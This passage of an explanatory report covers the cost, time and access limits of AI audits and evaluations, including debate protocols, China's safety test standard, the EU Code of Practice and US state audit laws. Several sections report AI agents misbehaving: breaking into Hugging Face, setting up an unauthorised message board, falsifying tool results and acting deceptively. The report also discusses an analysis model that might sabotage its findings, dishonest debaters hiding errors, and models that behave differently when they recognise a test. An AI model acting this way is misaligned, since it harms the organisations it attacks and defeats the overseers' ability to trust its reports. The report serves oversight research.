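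SearchAuditor gained 5.7 percentage points over a single reading, but used four times as many tokens and took more than five times as long. The gain came largely from auditing from different angles. In a smaller test on 300 records, replacing the two specialised audits with copies of the general one kept the number of model calls the same but lowered the share of fully correct audits from 31.7% to 27.3%. Replacing the adjudicator with a vote lowered it to 25.3%.

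Liang and colleagues also used the audits to restart failed runs of an agent based on Kimi K2.6 from the point SearchAuditor had flagged as the error. With the proposed repair, 17.4% of the runs reached the right answer, compared with 9.4% of those that simply started again. This is good evidence that the diagnoses are useful, because success was judged against a known answer.

Even so, two thirds of the audits were wrong in some respect, and the task was easier than a real audit. The auditing model knew that every run had failed. The researchers also dropped runs in which several errors mattered equally, the runs where an auditor most needs an overall view. The 50-million-token record in the earlier example is also almost 800 times as long as the average record in this test.

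### An audit of 1,200 agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers study what the agents had done together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August and published their report on 26 August.

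The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Its approximately 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up over 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought. Many were millions of tokens long. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

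Three people couldn't read this much in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The agents often directed trees of further agents and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators read excerpts and checked the analysis where they could. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

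Suppose the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, or 6.5 billion in total. Reading them all once would take almost three hours at the first rate limit and 16 minutes at the last. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 325,000 hours. At $1.20 per million tokens, $400,000 would pay for about 50 complete readings. Comparing every pair of transcripts would use as many tokens as 1,299 complete readings, cost about $10 million, and take 15 days at the highest limit.

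Wijk and colleagues instead traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to one coordinating agent, in some cases through several others, which no single transcript could show. The tracing also required a common timeline. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

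The main difficulty in the early visits was that much of the record was missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. In the end, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This kind of check takes very little computation, and any auditor who receives a selection of logs could run one.

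The analysis was also unreliable in places. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive action without making the deception clear. A second analysis agent that reviewed the case suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the action.

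GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for roughly 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, though he thinks that will probably change. It would have been useful to have a second model from another developer check at least a sample of the work. The totals of messages and agents are fairly reliable because they come mostly from simple searches, but the descriptions of what agents were trying to do depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

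The record also had limits. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) points out, in a summary under the same title, that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed scope.

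### Research that stands or falls as a whole

PaperBench can divide the reproduction of a paper into hundreds of criteria because the correct result is already known. Original research is harder to divide. The conclusion may not follow from the experiments even if the code runs, the statistics are right and the literature review is thorough.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional chip time to write its own paper. Researchers from the original teams reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

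The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Someone grading the experiments one at a time could have passed each one and missed this.

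AI reviewers did notice many of the same flaws. One reviewer, a copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. But it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, mostly by adding caveats. It's also unclear whether this reviewer could recognise a good paper, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate.

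Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because expert review of a whole work takes days per paper. At $60 an hour, three eight-hour days would cost $1,440, about as much as each agent spent on model credits, which was less than half of its $3,000 budget. Finding reviewers is harder than paying them, because few people know a question as well as someone who has worked on it for months. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review avoids some of this bias but can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

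### Splitting a judgement through debate

Because expert time is scarce, some researchers want to let a judge settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one such method, called debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right.

Suppose two models have read the 50-million-token record and give different counts of the files the agent deleted. The first model gives a count for each half of the record. The second picks a half where its own count differs, and the first then splits that half the same way. After 17 rounds, the disputed part is a page of about 400 tokens, and the judge can count the deletions on it. Both models still have to read the whole record, and the rounds have to run in sequence, but the judge reads less than a hundred-thousandth of the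 record.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave this idea a firmer basis in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Earlier theory had assumed the honest debater could carry out an impractically large computation. They consider a task that a person could in principle complete by following a long procedure, with human judgement needed at some steps. They prove that the honest debater can win with work that grows only slightly faster than the length of the procedure, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The number of human judgements needed to settle the debate stays constant however long the procedure is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge.

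Human judgements vary, so the paper also covers procedures in which each step has some probability of a given answer. For these, the proof assumes the result is stable, meaning that if every step's probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K × ε. The number of human judgements grows with K², so a procedure with K = 10 needs about 100 times as many as one with K = 1.

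The proof also assumes that people judge individual steps correctly, at least on average, that the debaters can predict those judgements, and that the honest debater can carry out the whole procedure. These assumptions fit the administrator account fairly well, because a debater can show the judge steps 40 and 900 together. They fit a research paper less well if its weakness lies in the overall balance of many choices and no short passage would settle the debate.

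Debate also runs into difficulty when the full procedure is too long to carry out and the debaters explore only parts of it. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can make a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. If one step in 100 is wrong and the honest debater has to guess which, it will pick a sound step 99 times out of 100 and appear to lose.

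In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras change debate so that the honest debater no longer has to find the error in its opponent's argument. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't identify the faulty claim either, it has no reliable way to exploit the estimates. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with computation comparable to its opponent's.

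This protocol also needs stable arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps that must all be true. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. An honest prover could therefore fail to establish a true claim if the claim is supported only by a long chain of such steps. This is much less likely when the claim has several independent lines of evidence.

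Experiments have tested simpler forms of debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judge models chose the right answer 76% of the time, up from 48% without a debate, and human judges 88%, up from 60%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics, debate had mixed results compared with a judge answering alone.

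The hidden-text result is more relevant to audits, where the debaters would have read a record that the judge has no time to read. But the stories were only a few thousand words long, and the questions had known answers. A 50-million-token record has about 37 million words, and the auditor may not know what to ask about it.

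## What laws and codes require, in numbers and in words

Few laws specify how much of such a record an auditor has to read, or how many of a model's outputs a developer has to test. China's main standard specifies how many test questions to use, and European and American rules set deadlines in days for reporting incidents. Most other duties depend on words such as "adequate", which could mean a few dollars' worth of computation or a few million dollars' worth.

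### China's fixed number of questions

The most exact numbers are in GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the registration of generative AI services that could shape public opinion. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Check | Minimum size | Pass mark |
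|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Safety of answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
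| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks, including inciting subversion of the state, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. Developers draw the questions at random from banks that they update at least once a month. The bank for testing the safety of answers must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the other two 500 each.

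Only the 90% pass mark for answers is in the standard's main text. The sample sizes and the other pass marks are in an appendix labelled "for Reference". CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The question tests take very little computation. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, the 2,600 answers cost $26, and the chip in the earlier illustration could generate them in under nine minutes with full batches. People have to judge 1,600 of the answers, which takes 80 hours at three minutes each and costs $1,600 at $20 an hour. Writing the 3,000 questions would take another 500 hours at ten minutes each.

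The 2,000 questions must also cover every language and format that the service offers. A service that works with text, images, audio and video in ten languages has 1,240 combinations of format, language and risk. A bank of 2,000 questions, the smallest permitted, would average fewer than two per combination.

### What 900 acceptable answers in 1,000 show

If a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is

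1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The model's true rate therefore probably lies between about 88% and 92%. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% would pass about half the time, one at 88% about 3% of the time, and one at 92% about 99% of the time. For a pass mark of 90%, 1,000 questions is a sensible number. The refusal tests are less precise, since 285 refusals in 300 give an interval of about 92% to 97%.

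A much larger test would be cheap if software graded it. With 100,000 questions, the margin of error would shrink to 0.2 points. Generating the answers would cost $1,000, and grading them with a judge model would cost $200. People would need 5,000 hours to check them all.

These intervals assume that the test questions are a random sample of all the questions of this kind that users might ask. That may not hold, because the standard suggests, as one safety measure, using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a developer trains the model on the same questions used to test it later, the score mostly measures how well the model has learned those questions. Monthly updates help only if they replace enough of the bank, and the standard doesn't specify how much to replace.

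The pass mark also applies to all the questions together, so a model can score well overall while failing every question on one subject. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on the promotion of terrorism or extremism and 50 on each of two other risks. A random half of the bank, 1,000 questions, would contain about 25 on each of these three risks. A model could fail all 75 and still score 92.5% if it answered everything else acceptably. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this without extra computation, although 25 questions would give only a rough measure of each risk.

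A model can pass the test with 100 unacceptable answers, so a pass reveals little about rare failures. Even 1,000 acceptable answers in a row would only show, by the rule of three, that the failure rate on such questions was below about 0.3%. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about 3 million acceptable answers in a row.

### Checks that grow with the data or the traffic

The question tests cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, but the cost of checking 10% of the training data grows with the data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, the check covers 1 trillion tokens, as many as the earlier service with a billion exchanges handles in a day. Running a classifier with 25 billion active parameters over them would again cost about $280,000. A classifier with 100 million parameters would cost about $1,100, and a keyword search would cost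 even less. The standard permits both keywords and classifiers, so the choice of tool can change the cost more than 200-fold.

A 10% sample is far larger than necessary for estimating the share of bad data, because the margin of error depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on the size of the collection. At a rate of 96%, the 4,000 items that people check give a margin of about 0.6 points, whether they come from a million documents or ten billion. For finding and removing individual documents, 10% is too little. The standard separately requires developers to filter all their training data before use, which takes ten times the computation of the 10% check with the same tool.

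For a popular service, the most expensive duty may be one that the rules don't quantify. Developers must monitor user inputs continuously and employ a number of monitoring staff "appropriate to the scale of the service". The two-stage monitor described earlier cost $19,000 a day for a billion exchanges. Checking only the users' side would cost less, but still far more each day than the $26 for the complete set of test answers.

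### How fast developers have to report incidents

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part for the most advanced ones. Developers that sign it promise to report serious incidents within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

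| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

They then update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

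Illinois requires less information, and its general deadline falls between the Code's two-day and five-day limits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72-hour report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. In Europe, the first report must also describe the chain of events that led to the incident, as far as the developer knows it, but a root cause analysis can come later.

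Reconstructing a chain of events can take a lot of reading. By the earlier estimate, a model could read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack once within three hours, but comparing every pair would take 15 days even at the highest rate limit, too long for the five-day deadline for a cyberattack. Wijk and colleagues published their findings four weeks after their first visit. They were delayed at first by missing records, a problem more chips would not have solved.

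Developers can meet short deadlines only if they have kept good logs. The Code acknowledges that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer becomes aware of an incident. The deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The Code partly counters this by requiring developers to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police and media reports.

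### "Adequate" computation in the EU Code

The Code doesn't set a minimum number of tokens, chips or euros for an evaluation. Its Appendix 3 requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for bringing out what a model can do, and mentions adjusting how much computation the model can use during a test. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it tools and software equivalent to those it will have in normal use.

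The meaning of "state-of-the-art" changes as models improve. AISI used to stop its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but later found that recent models kept solving more tasks as the limit rose to 50 million. For the suite of 500 runs described earlier, the higher limit raises the cost from $1,500 to $30,000. If a law had fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens, developers could still comply today while missing much of what their models can do. The open wording avoids this problem but is harder to enforce. Two developers could both claim to follow the state of the art with budgets that differ 20-fold, and a regulator would have to argue with each of them about whether its budget was large enough.

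The Code's rules on protecting models from theft define the standard outside threat as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 3 doesn't apply this figure to evaluations, but it gives an idea of what matching a capable misuser could involve. $1 million would pay for 12,500 attempts at about $80 each, which is McFadyen and colleagues' cost limit per run for The Last Ones. The group would have a 95% chance of at least one success even if only one attempt in 4,200 worked, while an evaluator who made five runs would almost certainly see none. Real attackers would get fewer attempts, since they also have to pay for staff and equipment, and repeated failures might alert the target.

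Evaluation teams must also receive "adequate compute budgets" that allow long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. Long runs and re-runs correspond to the tokens per run and the repeats in the earlier cost formula, and parallel runs shorten the wait. The list covers the right factors but sets no amounts. The teams also need engineering support to find software faults and refusals that would make a model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, they also get access to the model's activations, its chain of thought and a version with few or no safeguards.

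The Code is more specific about the qualifications people should have. Its examples are a PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published and recognised evaluation method, and three years of work in a relevant field.

One of the few counts in the Code applies to the report that developers send to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples show a reader what the test looked like, but they are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Even if all five were harmless, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 45%. Reading five agent records of 100,000 tokens each would take one person 25 hours.

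### What fits into 20 business days

The final text of the Code requires that evaluation teams have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

Twenty business days is four weeks, and a typical agent evaluation would need little of that for machine time. At 40 million tokens a minute, the limit that Wijk and colleagues started with, the 25 billion tokens of the 500-run suite take about ten and a half hours. Individual runs may last longer than that because their steps happen in sequence, but most of the four weeks would remain for preparing the tests and reading the results.

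Four weeks is too short to search for very rare failures in agents. An evaluator who used the full 40 million tokens a minute for all 28 days could complete about 32,000 runs of 50 million tokens each. If none failed, the evaluator could rule out a failure rate above about one in 11,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about seven years at the same speed. At $1.20 per million tokens, the four weeks of runs would cost $1.9 million, so most evaluators would run out of money before the four weeks ended.

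It is also too short for some experiments with people. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include studies of how much a model helps humans, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the sessions alone took eight weeks. The Code's wording, "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", allows such exceptions, but a developer in a hurry could easily treat the example duration as the norm.

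Developers also have to repeat the tests. They complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and again before they release a change that undermines their earlier reasons for calling it safe. They also send the AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training.

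### Paying for outsiders' computation

Developers that sign the Code must also have qualified outside evaluators test their models and give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, including a computing budget, on the same terms as the developers' own teams. After release, a suitable number of outside evaluators must have free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

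A developer could object that "adequate" has no upper limit. Outsiders who don't pay for their tokens have little reason to use fewer, and large tests before a release take up chips the developer could use for its own safety work. But a developer that controls the budget can use it to reward friendly evaluators.

Judging by the experiments described earlier, the case for the duty seems stronger. If a developer tests with 50 million tokens per attempt and an outside team can afford only 2.5 million, the outside team will tend to find the model less capable. Its report would make the model look safer and would be poor evidence against the developer's own result. The sums are also small for these companies. A $30,000 suite is 0.006% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the Illinois law treats a company as a large developer, and running the tests on its own chips costs a developer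 less than the listed price.

Publishing the budget would answer part of the objection and make favouritism easier to spot. The Code goes partway by requiring developers to describe to the AI Office what access and resources their own teams and the outside teams received, so the Office can compare the two budgets. The public may not be able to, because developers publish only a summary of these reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

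The requirement for outside testing has two exceptions. A developer is exempt if it looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed. It must run lightweight benchmarks and show that the new model scores no higher than the assessed one, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and it must have no other reason to expect greater risk.

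Like the cascade in monitoring, this second exception uses a lightweight test to determine whether a fuller one is needed, and it has the same weakness. If the lightweight test's token budget is too small, the test may miss an improvement that appears only in long runs, and the model then never gets the fuller test that would have found it.

### Fifteen companies or hundreds of models

The chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or give developers a quick way to contest the classification.

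The amount of testing that the Code requires depends heavily on how many models it turns out to cover. Every developer has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose testing for each risk takes $30,000 of computation and 20 business days from one team that works 240 days a year. If 15 providers each assess one model twice a year, the computation costs $3.6 million and the work occupies ten teams for a year. Assessing 300 models once each costs $36 million and occupies 100 teams. An industry of that size could afford the larger sum, but 100 teams with the right expertise would be hard to find.

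### Audits in Illinois and California

The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must each year hire an auditor who has no financial interest in them.

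The law therefore sets a precise figure for training computation but none for testing. Running the 25 billion tokens of the 500-run suite on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 5×10²¹ operations by the two-operations rule, or 1/20,000 of the training threshold. A legal minimum for testing could be many times larger than this suite and still add very little to what such a company already spends on chips.

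The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, which mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The amount of testing therefore depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose the framework commits the developer to a budget of at least 50 million tokens for every agent run. An auditor could check this with practically no computation by drawing 59 runs at random from the logs and looking up their budgets. If all 59 met the minimum, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all runs fell below it.

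A weakness of this approach is that a developer with a vague framework is easier to audit than one with a demanding framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and uses outside assessors. The auditor must also examine the company's internal controls and describe the audit methods. But a company that promised very little testing, and did it, could still receive a clean report.

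Access rules may also limit the computation. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid copying. An auditor who can't take the logs away would have to run a scanning model on the developer's machines or read a sample by hand.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act are very similar to the Illinois law apart from the audit. The common duties the firm lists are to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, and send state officials risk assessments and incident reports. None of these duties sets a minimum amount of testing.

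In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors. The larger one gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants will have to show their expertise and propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire a verification organization, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

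Developers may still have a reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Depending on how strict the agency's criteria are, this could encourage serious testing or lead companies to look for the least demanding auditor the state has approved.

The other bill, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive says its standards cover independence, transparency and integrity, which concern the auditor's conduct more than the amount of testing. In an analysis of an earlier version, the California State Assembly defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires. Under that definition, the registry would have little effect on AI developers until another California law required them to be audited.

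An approved organization in California may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but SB 813 doesn't require the company to supply computation. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, illustrates the possible expense with the $400,000 of free credits that OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who had to pay that much would need to include it in the fee, so a developer choosing between two approved auditors would find the one planning fewer tests cheaper. The agency could prevent this by including a minimum token budget or number of runs in its criteria.

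## What evaluators can carry out in the time and access they get

An outside evaluator who can pay for a test may still not be able to finish it. Developers often give outsiders access to a new model only shortly before release, and they cap how many tokens outsiders can use per minute. People also have to prepare the tests and read the results, and some steps can't start until others are finished.

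### The smallest of four limits

The number of runs an evaluator can complete is at most the smallest of three quantities:

- rate limit × testing window ÷ tokens per run
- compute budget ÷ cost per run
- staff hours ÷ staff hours per run

The fourth limit is the critical path. If it is longer than the testing window, the evaluator can't finish, no matter how large the other quantities are.

Suppose a suite has 200 tasks, and an agent attempts each one three times with 50 million tokens per attempt. The 600 runs need 30 billion tokens. At 1 million tokens a minute, they take 20.8 days. A five-day window allows 7.2 billion tokens, which is enough for 144 runs, or 24% of the total.

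Suppose also that the evaluator has $20,000, each run costs $60, and three people work 40 hours each during the window. They spend half their time preparing the tests and writing the report. The other half is enough for 240 runs at 15 minutes each. The table relaxes the limits one at a time and keeps each earlier change.

| Change | Rate limit allows | Money allows | Staff allow | Runs completed |
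|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 333 | 240 | 144 (24%) |
| Rate limit ten times higher | 1,440 | 333 | 240 | 240 (40%) |
| Three times as many staff | 1,440 | 333 | 720 | 333 (56%) |
| Free tokens | 1,440 | No limit | 720 | 600 (100%) |

The original rate limit caps the number of runs, so free tokens or a larger team would not allow any more. Once the developer raises that limit, the main constraint becomes staff, and then budget.

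A run of this size takes up to about ten hours by the earlier estimates, and the runs don't depend on each other, so the critical path doesn't limit the evaluator here. It becomes the limit if the evaluator also has to retest a repaired model, because the cycle of testing, diagnosis and retraining described earlier takes seven days, which is longer than a five-day window.

In fifteen minutes per run, a person can read about 5,000 tokens. The record of a 50-million-token run contains around 1.5 million tokens of new text if each of its 750 steps adds 2,000, so a model would have to do nearly all the reading.

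An evaluator with only 7.2 billion tokens could run all 200 tasks three times at 12 million tokens per run, but would miss abilities that appear only in longer runs. A better plan is to attempt each task once with 5 million tokens, which uses 1 billion in total. The remaining 6.2 billion is enough for 124 full-length runs of 50 million tokens, so the evaluator can attempt 41 of the unsolved tasks three times each.

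The 20.8 days are an upper estimate, since many runs finish early. AISI's average run cost about a sixth as much as its most expensive one. At that ratio, the whole suite would need 5 billion tokens and take three and a half days. But an evaluator can't count on runs finishing early, because an agent that keeps failing at hard tasks uses its whole budget.

### Days instead of weeks

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers said they had only days to study a model before release, when they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared one rate-limited access point with other testers. If four teams split 1 million tokens a minute equally, each could complete 36 of the 600 runs in five days, or 6%.

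According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit, and then got only four business days, or six calendar days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

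Those six days included a weekend, so only four were working days. In the worked example, six calendar days raise the share of the suite that can run within the rate limit from 24% to 29%, but four working days reduce the number of runs the staff can handle from 240 to 192.

SecureBio had less time than most outside evaluators. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice. At 1 million tokens a minute, evaluators could run 48% to 67% of the suite in that time if they started immediately.

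Developers can lift the rate limit when they want to. At the limit the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had on their last visit, the 30 billion tokens would take 75 minutes. Time on site was harder for them to get. OpenAI originally gave them two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Building a test can cost more than running it. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy information about them on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. A single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, while the tokens for all 600 runs cost $36,000.

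Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to evaluators' dependence on companies' goodwill. Companies give access voluntarily, so an evaluator who complains about a four-day window may not get access next time.

### Who does the testing

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification. METR, one of the best known, lists 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leadership and policy staff. Most of its funding comes from donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announces a grant of about $17 million. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses large numbers of free tokens from them.

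Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds METR has raised. In a forum post, Barnes explained that METR needs people who follow the latest safety research closely, and that it competes with AI developers to hire them.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, filled all five of its new positions with its first choices, according to its *18 Month Update* (2024). But its leaders spent much of their time raising money, and it was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring seven-figure sums.

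Some donors pay for computing directly. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for computation in July 2026, which would pay for the 30-billion-token suite about 16 times. It also lists $22.7 million of general support from the same donor in October.

Commercial firms may soon have far more money than the nonprofits. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That averages $200 million a year each, almost 12 times METR's 2024 grant. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work.

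Government institutes partly depend on the same small group of experts. AISI helps fund METR and works with it. The EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. At least one government unit uses software that METR built for running large-scale evaluations, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

### Machines, access, people or methods

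The shortage of machines is the easiest to fix. Running 30 billion tokens through a model with 100 billion active parameters would, by the two-operations rule, keep about 140 of the chips in the earlier illustration busy for five days. That is few for a company that serves the public, so a rate limit of 1 million tokens a minute mostly reflects the company's priorities.

Access is the first constraint for most outside evaluators, because the developer decides when they can start and how fast they can work. The EU Code's example of 20 business days is 28 calendar days, enough to complete all 600 runs even at the original rate limit. SecureBio got a fifth of that time.

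Even if developers gave every evaluator 20 business days, there would be too few evaluators to use them. By the earlier estimate, the Code's tests could occupy between 10 and 100 teams all year, depending on how many models it covers. Many evaluators also know only one of the risks well, so a biology team can't simply take over a cyber evaluation.

The shortage would also let more developers use the Code's exemption for those that cannot find a qualified evaluator, so more models could go on sale with only their developers' own tests. The shortage may affect the Illinois audits less, since checking whether a company has kept its promises takes less specialised knowledge than building new tests.

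Better methods are harder to obtain than any of these. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside a test's particular settings. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well in all 600 runs because it has noticed the test, the evaluator learns little more than they would from six runs.

For most tests before a release, developers could quickly remove the tightest limits by giving evaluators more time and a higher rate limit. Training more evaluators takes years, and nobody knows how long it will take to develop tests that a model can't recognise as tests.

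### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough:

- A model may cause serious harm inside the company long before its release.
- The risk depends on the company's monitors and procedures as well as on the model.
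- Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

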